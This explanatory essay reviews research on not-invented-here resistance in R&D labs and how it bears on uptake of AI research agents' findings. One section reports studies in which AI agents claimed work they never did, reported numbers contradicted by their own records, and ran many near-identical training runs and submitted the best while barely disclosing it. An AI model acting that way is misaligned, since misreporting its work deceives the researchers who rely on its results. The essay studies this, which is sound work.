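# Not-invented-here resistance in research organizations and the uptake of AI-generated safety findings

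## What not-invented-here resistance is and how it is explained

Not-invented-here bias is the tendency to value knowledge less than the evidence justifies because it comes from outside one's own group. Engineers coined the phrase, and management researchers have studied the tendency since the 1960s, mostly in the research and development (R&D) departments of manufacturing companies. They often call it the not-invented-here syndrome, or NIH. They count knowledge as external if it comes from another team, organization, field or place. AI systems have recently become another possible source of it, since some now propose research ideas, run the experiments and write up the results, which people then have to evaluate.

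The VDMA, a German engineering association with more than 3,100 member companies, met not-invented-here resistance when it tried to interest its members in outside help. Working with some of them, it picked six unsolved technical problems and posted them to solution providers around the world. Nearly 20 proposals came back for each problem. Many were feasible and well thought out, but the member companies adopted none. Their developers insisted on building their own solutions, and the association eventually shelved the initiative with the problems still unsolved. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) retells the case from an earlier article by Lüttgens and colleagues.

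Zero acceptances out of more than a hundred proposals is striking, but the count does not show why the proposals were rejected, and companies turn proposals down for many reasons. Hannen and colleagues argue that the ordinary reasons do not fully account for such systematic refusal. This is plausible, but they report no test in which the developers judged the proposals without knowing who had sent them.

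### Attitude, behavior and ordinary reasons to decline

Disliking outside ideas is an attitude, meaning a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favor or disfavor, while turning such ideas down or using them half-heartedly is behavior. The two don't always match. An engineer who dislikes outside ideas may still use one because her manager orders it, and a colleague who welcomes them may turn one down because the license costs too much. Anyone who watches only their behavior will miss the engineer's bias and may wrongly suspect her colleague of it.

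Organizations can decline outside knowledge for ordinary reasons. Hannen and colleagues mention the cost of taking it in, worries about intellectual property, incompatible technology and the risk of unproven ideas. *How Teams Overcome the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, a student course paper by Kongsansatean, Danskin and colleagues (2013), adds the risk of exposing trade secrets and losing control over a project's timing. It also points out that a company may have good reason to develop the knowledge its core business depends on in-house.

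In practice, the bias is hard to separate from ordinary reasons for rejecting external knowledge. In the model that management scholar Frank Piller (2021) presented to a university audience in *Not Invented Here*, people with the bias underestimate how useful external knowledge would be and overestimate what it would cost to use. An objection that something is "too expensive to integrate" may therefore be a sober estimate or a result of the bias. Distinguishing the two requires further evidence, such as an independent cost estimate or a comparable in-house proposal that the same people accepted without objection.

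### From engineers' folklore to a theory of attitudes

The idea of not-invented-here resistance began as folklore among R&D engineers, which Katz and Allen (1980) described in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*. The engineers held that a group whose membership has hardly changed for several years comes to believe that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its specialty and that its competitors are too far behind to be worth looking at.

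An early study of not-invented-here resistance is Clagett's (1967) MIT master's thesis, *Receptivity to innovation*, which drew on experience at an engineering research center where outside technologies had often failed to take hold. According to Kongsansatean and colleagues, Clagett examined eight cases, some successful and some not, in which production sites of a large American firm received new processes from the firm's own central R&D unit. Because the "outside" source was another part of the same company, these cases may be relevant to AI systems that a laboratory runs itself. According to Hussinger and Wastyn's *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, Clagett advised that engineers at the production site take part from the time the problem is defined, and that whoever introduces the innovation work on removing obstacles to it instead of trying to build support.

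Katz and Allen then looked for the syndrome in 50 project groups at one corporate laboratory, comparing how long members had worked together with how managers rated the group and how much its members talked to outsiders. They did not ask the engineers what they thought of outside ideas, and this has caused confusion since. Takahashi and Inamizu (2012), in *Mysteries of NIH Syndrome*, object that Katz and Allen used the term for a decline in performance as teams grew older, while later researchers cite them as if they had shown that teams believe they are self-sufficient. The objection is fair about what Katz and Allen measured, although they did start from the idea that a group comes to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge.

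Antons and Piller (2015), in *Opening the black box of "not invented here"*, shifted the focus to attitude. They define NIH as a bias that arises from an individual's negative attitude toward knowledge that has to cross a disciplinary, spatial or functional boundary. The bias leads the person to underuse that knowledge or reject it outright. This definition places the syndrome first in the individual, even if it later affects a team or company, and researchers can try to measure it directly. Antons, Declerck and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the not-invented-here syndrome*, developed both explicit and implicit measures. Implicit measures are useful because, as Piller remarks, people may not know that they hold the attitude, or may not want to admit it.

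Under the stricter definition, some popular anecdotes are weaker evidence of not-invented-here resistance. Piller lists famous scientists who rejected others' ideas, including Galileo, who dismissed Kepler's view that the moon causes the tides, and Huygens and Leibniz, who would not accept Newton's universal gravity. But Huygens and Leibniz had a serious objection: Newton had not explained how one body could pull on another across empty space. It is therefore a guess that they rejected the theory because it was Newton's.

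### Five functions of the attitude

Antons and Piller draw on the psychology of attitudes to explain why a competent researcher would hold on to an attitude that deprives her of useful results. In that account, people keep an attitude because it serves a function for them. Antons and Piller distinguish five such functions, and Piller pairs each with a familiar bias in judgment.

One function of not-invented-here resistance is to protect a person's self-image. An engineer whose company tells her to build a foreign firm's technology into her design may take the instruction as a judgment on her own engineering. A practitioner quoted by Piller describes R&D employees who reason that asking for outside help would "just prove that I'm too stupid". This function corresponds to the self-serving bias, in which people credit their successes to their own ability and blame failures on circumstances,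 so their own ideas seem more likely to work than anyone else's.

The attitude can also protect a group's standing. Hannen and colleagues give the example of combustion engineers at a carmaker when electric motors arrive. Each engineer might learn the new technology without much trouble, but the group's standing is at risk, and rejecting the newcomers' knowledge defends it. Piller links this to intergroup bias, which ranges from mild favoritism toward one's own group to open disparagement of the other.

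Some people reject outside knowledge to express their values. Hannen and colleagues mention an environmentalist who dismisses ideas that rely on a potentially toxic material. A laboratory equivalent could be a chemist who refuses an outside coating recipe because of its solvent. Toxicity is a good reason to refuse a recipe, so this is not-invented-here bias only if the chemist would have accepted an equally toxic in-house recipe. Piller's corresponding bias is a preference for inaction when the consequences of acting are unclear or possibly bad. The outside initiative then lapses without anyone deciding against it.

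Resistance also serves to keep beliefs consistent. For example, a laboratory might have blamed a recurring failure on impure samples for years, then receive a report from elsewhere that the cause is temperature. The staff notice the report's one shaky measurement and remember mainly that. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, and more readily accept, information that agrees with what one already thinks.

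The last function is to secure rewards. Chen (2020), in *Why do we not listen to outside wisdom and evidence?*, points out that creating one's own knowledge often brings more money and recognition than adopting someone else's. A scientist whose promotion depends on patents in her own name gains little by showing that another laboratory's method works well. Piller adds ownership bias, the habit of valuing something more because it is one's own, which leads people to spend more on keeping their own idea alive than a comparable outside idea would cost. Of the five functions, this one is closest to self-interest. The scientist may be acting sensibly for herself but to her employer's detriment, and a different promotion rule might change her behavior without changing her views.

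The same refusal could serve any of the five functions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a new bonus scheme will not comfort an engineer who feels humiliated. The list comes from general theory about attitudes, and the examples illustrate it but do not test it, so neither shows how often each function is at work in real laboratories.

### Group identity and the choice of whom to resist

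Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, explains the group-protecting function more fully. It holds that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well with others. A finding from another group forces such a comparison. Accepting it can feel like admitting that one's own group did worse work, and rejecting it restores the group's standing.

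Hussinger and Wastyn draw a more specific prediction from this. If employees resist outside knowledge because comparison with outsiders hurts, resistance should be strongest toward outsiders who resemble them, since employees naturally compare themselves with a rival in the same market or technology but not with a supplier. In a sample of German manufacturing firms, they found internal resistance when firms acquired knowledge from competitors, but not when it came from suppliers, customers or universities. The most successful firms were the most likely to show this resistance, which Hussinger and Wastyn attribute to employees identifying more strongly with a successful company.

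This result fits poorly with the popular account of the syndrome, in which a closed group looks down on everything from outside, because these firms resisted outside knowledge selectively. The identity explanation fits well, but competitors also differ from universities in other ways. A rival has reasons to withhold details, and dealing with one raises more legal concerns, so some of the resistance to competitors' knowledge may have been caution.

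### Absorptive capacity, and why expertise cuts both ways

A laboratory may also be unable, not just unwilling, to use information from outside. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) introduced that term for an organization's ability to recognize the value of new external information, take it in and apply it.

They argue that the ability depends largely on what the organization already knows. People learn by linking new things to what they already know, so those with more related knowledge can learn more. In a 1984 study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what the various programming concepts meant. A company's in-house research therefore produces results and also keeps its staff able to understand other people's. A company needs more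 research of its own to use outside knowledge that is harder to learn or less targeted to its needs.

An organization's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its members can absorb, because they also have to pass knowledge to one another, which requires a shared language. A group whose members all have the same training and specialized vocabulary communicates very well internally but may lose touch with everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that in the extreme case, the members' expertise overlaps so much and becomes so specialized that it blocks outside knowledge and produces the not-invented-here syndrome. They offer this as a possible explanation of why long-standing teams in the laboratory Katz and Allen studied talked less to outsiders.

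The in-house expertise that a laboratory needs to judge outside work can thus feed resistance to it. An expert has the background to evaluate an outside result, but also settled methods, like-minded colleagues, and a reputation built on knowing the subject. A result in a field she knows nothing about would threaten none of these. However, expertise does not always increase resistance. Hannen and colleagues cite a study of 169 small and medium-sized Danish firms in which a strong company culture for newcomers was associated with more not-invented-here resistance, but less so where the firm's knowledge was highly specialized.

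Cohen and Levinthal also describe how resistance can arise without bias. Suppose a company reasonably decides not to invest in a new field. Without expertise there, it does not grasp the early signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to change its mind. Meanwhile, catching up gets more expensive because each round of learning builds on the one before. Even if the company notices the opportunity later, the investment may no longer be worth making. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. From the outside it looks like stubborn rejection of new ideas, but the company may have acted rationally at every step, in which case its behavior is pathological "only in retrospect".

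The distinction matters in practice. A locked-out laboratory cannot understand the evidence for an outside finding, so it needs people who know the field. Appeals to open-mindedness will do little, because the laboratory is not discounting the evidence.

### Four places where a finding can get lost

Several people have to take up outside knowledge before an organization uses it. Hannen and colleagues describe this process with a model of organizational learning that Mary Crossan and colleagues published in 1999. The model has four stages: intuiting (someone notices a possibility), interpreting (people work out what it means for them), integrating (the practice spreads across groups) and institutionalizing (the organization turns it into routine). Hannen and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented but realistic example, in which high-tech adhesives arrive at a company that welds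 its metal parts.

An engineer is looking for ways to make production more efficient. She has spent her career on welding and thinks poorly of glue. When she scans what other manufacturers do, it does not occur to her that new adhesives are an option. She passes over the finding at the first stage without knowing it.

Now suppose a colleague without her prejudice does notice the adhesives. He checks them against the company's products and existing processes, concludes that they would be more efficient, and proposes them to his group. The group, or one or two powerful people in it, distrusts the technology and rates it poorly. This time there is at least a proposal and a refusal, as there was with the VDMA's members.

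If the colleague persuades his group, one plant and one engineering department may start bonding with adhesives. Other plants hear about it and keep welding because the method comes from another group, even though it has been shown to work inside their own company.

Finally, top management may decide to make adhesives the standard. Managers at the production sites, afraid of losing influence, join with the sales managers and argue that the change would ask too much of the workforce. The plan goes on hold. Before calling this bias, an observer would have to find out whether the workforce really could not cope, since overloading people is also an ordinary reason to wait.

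Losses along such a route multiply. If each stage let through three useful findings in four, fewer than a third would survive all four (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.32). Hannen and colleagues expect the bias to do most harm in the first two stages, since a finding that nobody notices or takes seriously never reaches the later ones. A chief technology officer can overlook a good idea as easily as a junior engineer can. The bias also reinforces itself, because people who frequently reject outside knowledge come to think even less of it. This framework suggests where to look for losses, but it isn't based on measured loss rates. Studies that rely on records of rejected proposals will miss the losses at the first stage, because those leave no record.

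### Findings from AI research agents

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its agents for alignment problems automated alignment researchers, or AARs. An agent's findings may count as external even if it runs on a laboratory's own computers and works on a question that the laboratory's staff chose. Hannen and colleagues count knowledge as external when it originates outside the group to which a person belongs, and the production sites Clagett studied resisted processes from their own company's R&D unit. If researchers do not regard the agent as one of them, its finding is external to them, since nobody on the team had the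 idea or did the experiment. The researcher who set the agent its task may instead think of the result as hers, and ownership bias would then push her to overrate it. The same finding could therefore be external to one person and internal to a colleague.

How much resistance follows from this is hard to predict from the theories above, because they were developed with human sources in mind and studied mostly in industrial firms. Große Kathöfer and Leker extended the research to universities in *Knowledge Transfer in Academia*, with a sample of 166 Austrian professors of physics and engineering, whose work is somewhat closer to that of alignment researchers. On the social identity account, an agent that does the same job as the researchers invites an uncomfortable comparison, which should increase resistance. But an in-house agent does not belong to a rival company, which may reduce it. Lower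 trust can also be justified by a source's error record or the difficulty of checking its work. A researcher who discounts an agent's results for either reason, and by about the right amount, is not showing not-invented-here bias.

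## Why written results are hard to use without their authors

A laboratory may leave an outside result unused because its staff cannot get it to work from the written description, even if they want to use it. This is the main alternative to bias as an explanation, and the problem can affect even experts in the same field.

One reason written results are hard to use without their authors is that people can do things they cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, gave this reason in the 1950s. He called such know-how tacit knowledge. Swimmers, for instance, stay afloat partly by not emptying their lungs completely when they breathe out, but probably few of them know this. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) gives this example and quotes Polanyi's conclusion that a skill nobody can specify passes only by example, from master to apprentice.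 If so, researchers can write down everything they are able to and still leave out something a reader needs.

### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. It was neither large nor expensive, and anyone who had built one before could build the simplest version in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the know-how spread. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and later at five North American ones. The laser is a useful case because it is easy to tell whether a laboratory has built one that works.

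Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser also failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what a reader could miss when building a laser from a correct circuit diagram, since circuit diagrams do not show distances. The reader would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) too high for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

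The originators did not always know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossibly difficult. Meanwhile, another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

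Competing laboratories withheld some of the missing knowledge, so not all of it was tacit. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth, but "not the whole truth". Laboratories also showed little interest in asking each other for help. When Collins told one laboratory about another's useful progress, it made no attempt to get in touch. Collins attributes the lack of cooperation mainly to competition, but his interviews do not rule out not-invented-here resistance, which could look the same. He also concedes that the laser suits his argument unusually well, since the field was new and much of the know-how was visible in the equipment.

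### The quality factor of sapphire

A later case shows how a gap in know-how can lead to distrust. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists wanted a material with a high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement. Until the summer of 1999, none of them got above about 50 million. Collins (2000) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* that some Western scientists came to doubt the Russian figures.

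They had reasons to doubt the result besides the nationality of its source. Their own attempts had failed, and the Russian crystals might have been special. But there was also a reason to believe the higher figure. Mistakes in this experiment tend to make Q look too low, because energy can leak out in many ways and very little can make a crystal ring for longer than it should.

A group from the University of Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q, but the Glasgow group learned a lot by watching Checkhov. They had hung the crystal from steel piano wire, while he used fine silk thread and a much shorter suspension. He also halved the time they spent pumping out air before each run, accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. The Russians had written that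 a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, but they couldn't put the right amount of grease into words. Checkhov sometimes applied it by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. Above all, he was patient. The Glasgow group had been inclined to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, but he would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. An Australian group also briefly reported its own replication, so visits are not the only way to succeed.

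The visits also built trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group believed the Russian results, and it kept trying through months of failure. It kept its trust even after Checkhov made a mistake. He had left the group a piece of sapphire that he said had a high Q, but in three weeks, with twenty different suspensions, the group got no higher than about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had thought. The trust turned out to be justified, but a careful and likable visitor could presumably convince people of a wrong result in the same way.

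Collins suggests that scientists report how hard an experiment was: how long the first success took, how many runs it needed, and how many runs a success still needs. A reader who knows that the originators struggled for 17 months, to take his made-up example, is less likely to decide after three weeks that the result is false.

### Sticky information

Von Hippel defines the stickiness of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the people as well as the information. Tacit knowledge is sticky, but so is explicit information if the recipient lacks the background to use it or its owner charges for access.

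Information can also be sticky because there is so much of it, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who said that the crucial detail in copying a gravitational-wave detector might be that the technician weighs down the glued parts with a copy of *Physical Review*. Transferring technology can be expensive even when both sides cooperate. In 26 international transfers that the economist David Teece studied, transfer costs ranged from 2% to 59% of the total project cost and averaged 19%.

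When information is hard to move, it may be easier to take the work to the information. Von Hippel describes engineers who investigated 27 faults in machines for assembling circuit boards. The work moved between the factory and their development laboratory, two to three hours away by car, about twice per fault on average. The engineers had to experiment at the factory to find out which facts were relevant, so the factory could not simply have sent them those facts. Another solution is to divide the task. Makers of custom chips, for instance, built their knowledge of the manufacturing process into design software. Customers, who knew what they needed the chips for, used the software to design their own circuits.

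Redeveloping an outside method in-house may therefore cost a team less than adapting it, because the team already has the sticky information about its own equipment, data and constraints. This may have been true for the engineers in the German association who insisted on building their own solutions, since the proposals came from outsiders who probably knew little about their factories.

### Transfers inside companies

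In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) compared motivation and knowledge as barriers in the same set of cases. The study covered eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox, that were trying to copy practices from the unit that did them best to another unit. The practices ranged from software development procedures to accounting methods. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the source, the recipient and a third party in each transfer, and received 271 back, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices.

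The questionnaires measured delays, overspending, dissatisfaction and problems at each stage of the transfer, along with nine possible barriers. Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which weights the two sets of measures so that their weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. A barrier with a larger weight contributes more to the correlation with transfer difficulty.

The recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, 0.53. Causal ambiguity, meaning that people could not say exactly why the practice worked, had a weight of 0.34, and a strained or distant relationship between the units had a weight of 0.33. The recipient's lack of motivation, under which Szulanski places not-invented-here resistance, had a weight of only 0.18. Szulanski concludes that companies relying on incentives alone are addressing the wrong problem, and would do better to improve units'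 ability to learn, strengthen the relationships between them, and work out why their practices succeed.

This weakens the claim that bias is the main barrier, though less than it might appear from the numbers. The motivation scale measured whether the recipient saw any benefit in 14 activities, such as planning the transfer or assigning staff to it full time. A unit could score badly because it was overworked, or score well despite looking down on its colleagues. Szulanski counts a strained relationship as a knowledge barrier because it hampers communication, but hostility between groups could cause the strain. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people may remember the relationship as worse than it was after a painful transfer. Only 87 of the questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis, although the three largest barriers stayed in the same order when Szulanski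 dropped one measure and could include 142.

More importantly, all these transfers had gone ahead. The recipients had been using the new practice for four to eight months, and Szulanski could not get access to transfers that companies had abandoned. A practice that a unit rejected at once would never have entered the sample, and Hannen and colleagues expect bias to do most of its harm at that early stage. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that once a unit has agreed to adopt a practice, lack of knowledge hinders adoption more than lack of motivation.

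### Reports by AI agents

Some of these barriers should be lower when the source is an AI research agent. It has no career to protect from rival laboratories. It can keep a record of every failed run, which would supply the information about difficulty that Collins wanted, and it can answer questions for as long as people have them. Alignment experiments also run largely in code, which specifies much that a paper on lasers leaves out. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study in which agents rebuilt social-science results, recommends treating code as the authoritative account of what researchers did and the paper as the explanation of why. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI-run science is easier to reproduce because AI systems can record experiments in much greater detail than people do.

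Records of how an AI agent produced its results are often missing. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of autonomous research agents come with their code, but only 38% come with their seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and traces (the logs of what the agent did). Without seeds and traces, other researchers may be unable to rerun the work.

A paper's results may be hard to reproduce even with all of its files. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published machine learning papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without the trained models and 12% of those without code. These figures depend on the agent's skill as well as the papers' clarity, so they do not show how well a human expert would do. *RECLAIM* also cites a 2019 effort that reproduced 162 of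 255 papers without using their authors' code, so the text alone can be enough to reproduce many machine learning papers.

The larger problem is that an agent's report may not match its work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 results, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that its own records contradicted. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a paper had to meet every integrity condition to pass. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company regrade 30 of the agents' papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the agents' makers in the same order.

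Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run. A reader who only searches the files for a reported number will therefore find most of the unsupported ones and think they are confirmed. The team wrote a program that checks whether a number comes from the right source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but they could also trace more than half of those it did not certify. Rejecting every uncertified number would therefore have discarded many sound results.

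An agent's explanations need checking too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Asking such an agent why its method works could produce a fluent answer that leaves out the real reason. Logs help reveal such omissions. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a language model to look for flaws such as selective reporting in the work of two earlier AI research systems. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

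None of these studies measured how well human researchers can use an agent's report when it is accurate. The laser and sapphire cases suggest that even an accurate report would be somewhat hard to use, because its readers have not done the work. An alignment researcher who studies an agent's report and then explains the method to a colleague is like the people who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. She may not know which settings are delicate or how many attempts a success normally takes. The agent may know little about the conditions in which others want to use its method, and one method from Anthropic's AARs failed to carry over to production. The researcher could get some of the missing practice by rerunning the main experiments herself and varying them, but this would take time, so a busy team might put a finding aside without being biased against its source.

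## Team tenure and communication in R&D laboratories

Much of the know-how in the laser and sapphire cases spread through visits and conversations, so a team that stops talking to outsiders may lose results it would otherwise have used. According to the engineers' folklore, this happens to groups whose members stay the same for years. Katz and Allen tested the idea and found that long-serving groups did talk less and get lower ratings, but it is much less clear whether not-invented-here resistance was the reason.

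### Fifty project groups at one site

The laboratory belonged to a large American corporation and was separate from its other sites. Its 345 engineers and scientists worked in 61 project groups on long-term problems such as fiber forming and urethane development, and 50 of the groups supplied complete enough data. On a randomly chosen day each week for 15 weeks, the engineers and scientists listed everyone they had talked to about work, inside or outside the laboratory, and how often. They left out social conversations and written communication. The response rate was 93%, and both parties reported 68% of the conversations within the laboratory.

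Seven department managers and two laboratory directors rated the technical performance of the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. An average of 4.7 of them rated each project, and they largely agreed. Katz (1980) adds in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, a companion paper on the same laboratory, that the managers did not know the purpose of the study. None of them could easily tell afterwards which groups had been together longest, so prejudice against long-standing teams probably did not shape the ratings.

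For each group, Katz and Allen averaged the number of years its members had spent on the project. The averages ran from several months to almost 13 years. They then sorted the groups by this average into five bands of ten:

| Mean time on the project | Mean performance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 | 0.70 |
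| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 | 0.52 |

The three middle tenure bands scored almost the same. The longest-serving groups scored 0.75 points below the band before them, a large gap given how little the groups within either band differed. If tenure made no difference, chance would produce differences this large among the five bands less than one time in 20. The newest groups varied most, so some of them must have worked well almost from the start. The published version of the study, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), reports that performance rises for the first year and a half, holds steady, and has dropped noticeably by five years.

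### The fitted curve

Katz and Allen also summarized the pattern in a formula, where Y is performance, X is mean tenure in years and e is about 2.718:

Y = 4.89 × X^0.27 × e^(−0.10X)

The factor X^0.27 grows with tenure, quickly at first and then more slowly. They put this down to team building, as members learn the technology and what their colleagues can do. The factor e^(−0.10X) shrinks by almost 10% a year. Performance peaks when the first factor's proportional growth rate, 0.27/X, equals the second's rate of decline, 0.10, which happens at 2.7 years. The formula gives a performance of about 4.4 at one year, 4.9 at the peak, 4.6 at five years and 3.9 at eight.

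They suggest that the shrinking factor might reflect the not-invented-here syndrome, but concede that they had not determined its causes. The ratings don't separate the two factors, because any curve that rises and then falls can be written as a growing factor multiplied by a shrinking one, whatever caused it.

The formula also fits better than it should, because they fitted it to moving averages over groups of similar tenure instead of the individual ratings. Averaging cancels out much of the variation unrelated to tenure, and neighboring averages come largely from the same groups, so the points fall close to a smooth curve. The formula accounts for more than 80% of the variation in these averages. When Katz fitted a simpler curve to the original ratings, the correlation was 0.29, so the curve accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.29 squared). That curve fits a plateau poorly, so 8%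 may be too low, but even sorting the groups into the five tenure bands accounts for only about 20%. A manager could therefore infer little about a group's performance from its tenure alone.

Katz found no clear relation between a group's performance and its spread of tenures when he measured the spread relative to the group's average tenure. He made this adjustment because groups with a higher average tenure tend to have a wider spread. He and Allen had earlier reported, from smoothed data, that groups with a moderate spread did best, which seemed to support gradual turnover. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also show the effect of team age as a smoothed curve, which hides how scattered the performance ratings were.

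### Old teams or old engineers

Long-serving groups also had older members, whose skills might have been out of date. To separate the two explanations, Katz and Allen calculated partial correlations for the 30 groups with a mean tenure of at least 2.5 years, the range in which performance fell. A partial correlation measures how closely two variables are related after accounting for a third.

Among these groups, the correlation between performance and time on the project was −0.39, weakening to −0.28 after controlling for age. The correlation between performance and age was also −0.28, but it almost vanished (−0.08) after controlling for time on the project. With that same control, years with the company had a weak positive correlation with performance (0.20). Long-serving employees may therefore do well if they don't stay on one project too long.

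This favors team tenure over age as the explanation but does not settle the matter. With 30 groups, a partial correlation of 0.28 or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven.

Katz also went back to look at promotions, to check whether the company had put its weaker engineers in the long-serving groups. The company evidently did not regard these engineers as less able. Over five years, 13% of them rose to higher management, compared with 15% of engineers from groups in the middle bands. On a separate career ladder for technical skill, the figures were 19% for the long-serving groups and 12% for the middle bands.

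Talking less also seemed to be a habit of the group more than of the individual. Engineers' own years on a project did not predict how much they talked. In long-serving groups, engineers with less than five years on the project talked roughly as little as the veterans, while veterans in newer groups talked roughly as much as their colleagues. Newcomers may thus adopt a team's habits instead of changing them, so rotating staff may not revive the team.

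### Less talk, inside the team too

Consistent with the folklore, groups that had been together longer talked less with outside professionals, such as university researchers and consultants. Among the 30 groups with at least 2.5 years' mean tenure, the correlation was −0.32. Members also talked less to one another, although Katz and Allen had expected them to become more close-knit and talk more. Contact with the rest of the laboratory, and with suppliers and customers, did not change much. When Katz compared all five bands, he found one further decline, in conversations with other divisions of the company such as marketing and manufacturing.

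The not-invented-here explanation does not easily account for the reduced communication within teams. Engineers who think that only their own group has good ideas should still want to discuss those ideas with each other. Katz and Allen suggest that members had become so specialized that they had less to discuss, or had settled into routines that raised fewer problems. Either could also reduce conversations with outsiders, even if no one thought less of outsiders' work. Katz adds that the long-serving groups reported reading about as many professional journals as groups in the middle tenure bands. People may overstate how much they read, but groups that had dismissed outside work would be expected to report reading less.

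### Which conversations mattered

Talking less to outsiders does not necessarily harm a project. Earlier research summarized by Katz and Allen found that research groups do better when they talk more with outside professionals, while development groups, which turn known ideas into new products and processes, do better when they talk more with marketing and manufacturing. Katz and Allen therefore separately analyzed research groups, development groups, and technical service groups, which improve existing products and processes.

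If less talk of some kind explains the drop in performance, the correlation between tenure and performance should move toward zero once that kind of talk is allowed for. The results for groups with a mean tenure of at least 2.5 years were:

| Correlation between tenure and performance | Development (12 groups) | Technical service (12 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any allowance | −0.39 | −0.44 |
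| Allowing for talk within the group | −0.46 | −0.20 |
| Allowing for talk with other divisions | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Allowing for talk with outside professionals | −0.42 | −0.36 |

Communication with other divisions is the only kind that explains much of the drop in development groups, while communication within the group is the main factor in technical service groups. Communication with outside professionals, the kind closest to the engineers' folklore, explains none of the drop in development groups and little of it in technical service groups.

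Katz argues that losing touch with marketing and manufacturing also fits the syndrome, because R&D staff often see those divisions as rivals. That is reasonable for development groups, but it does not apply to technical service groups, where the conversations that mattered were among the members themselves. Development groups may also get outside knowledge through a gatekeeper, a member well connected to both colleagues and outside experts, and none of the five longest-serving development groups had one.

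With 12 groups of each type, a few unusual projects could have produced any of these differences. Only six research groups had been together long enough to include, too few for the same analysis. Their contact with outside professionals tended to fall with tenure (a correlation of −0.51), but with six groups, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

Katz then used all 50 groups to test whether tenure still helped to predict performance after controlling for all three kinds of conversation. It did not add significantly for any type of project, which he took as a sign that tenure affects performance through communication. But these samples were also small. Among the 17 technical service groups, adding tenure raised the explained share of variation in performance from 14% to 31%. An effect that large would matter if it were real, and it missed significance because there were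 so few groups.

### From fewer conversations to rejected ideas

Katz and Allen conclude that the isolation of long-serving groups is strong evidence of not-invented-here syndrome. However, they had no record of groups rejecting outside ideas. An engineer who makes half as many calls as before may have learned whom to call, or may be working on something that few outsiders know about. Katz acknowledges that a group's low opinion of outsiders might be justified. A group that is ahead of its competitors loses little by ignoring them, and its attitude would not count as bias.

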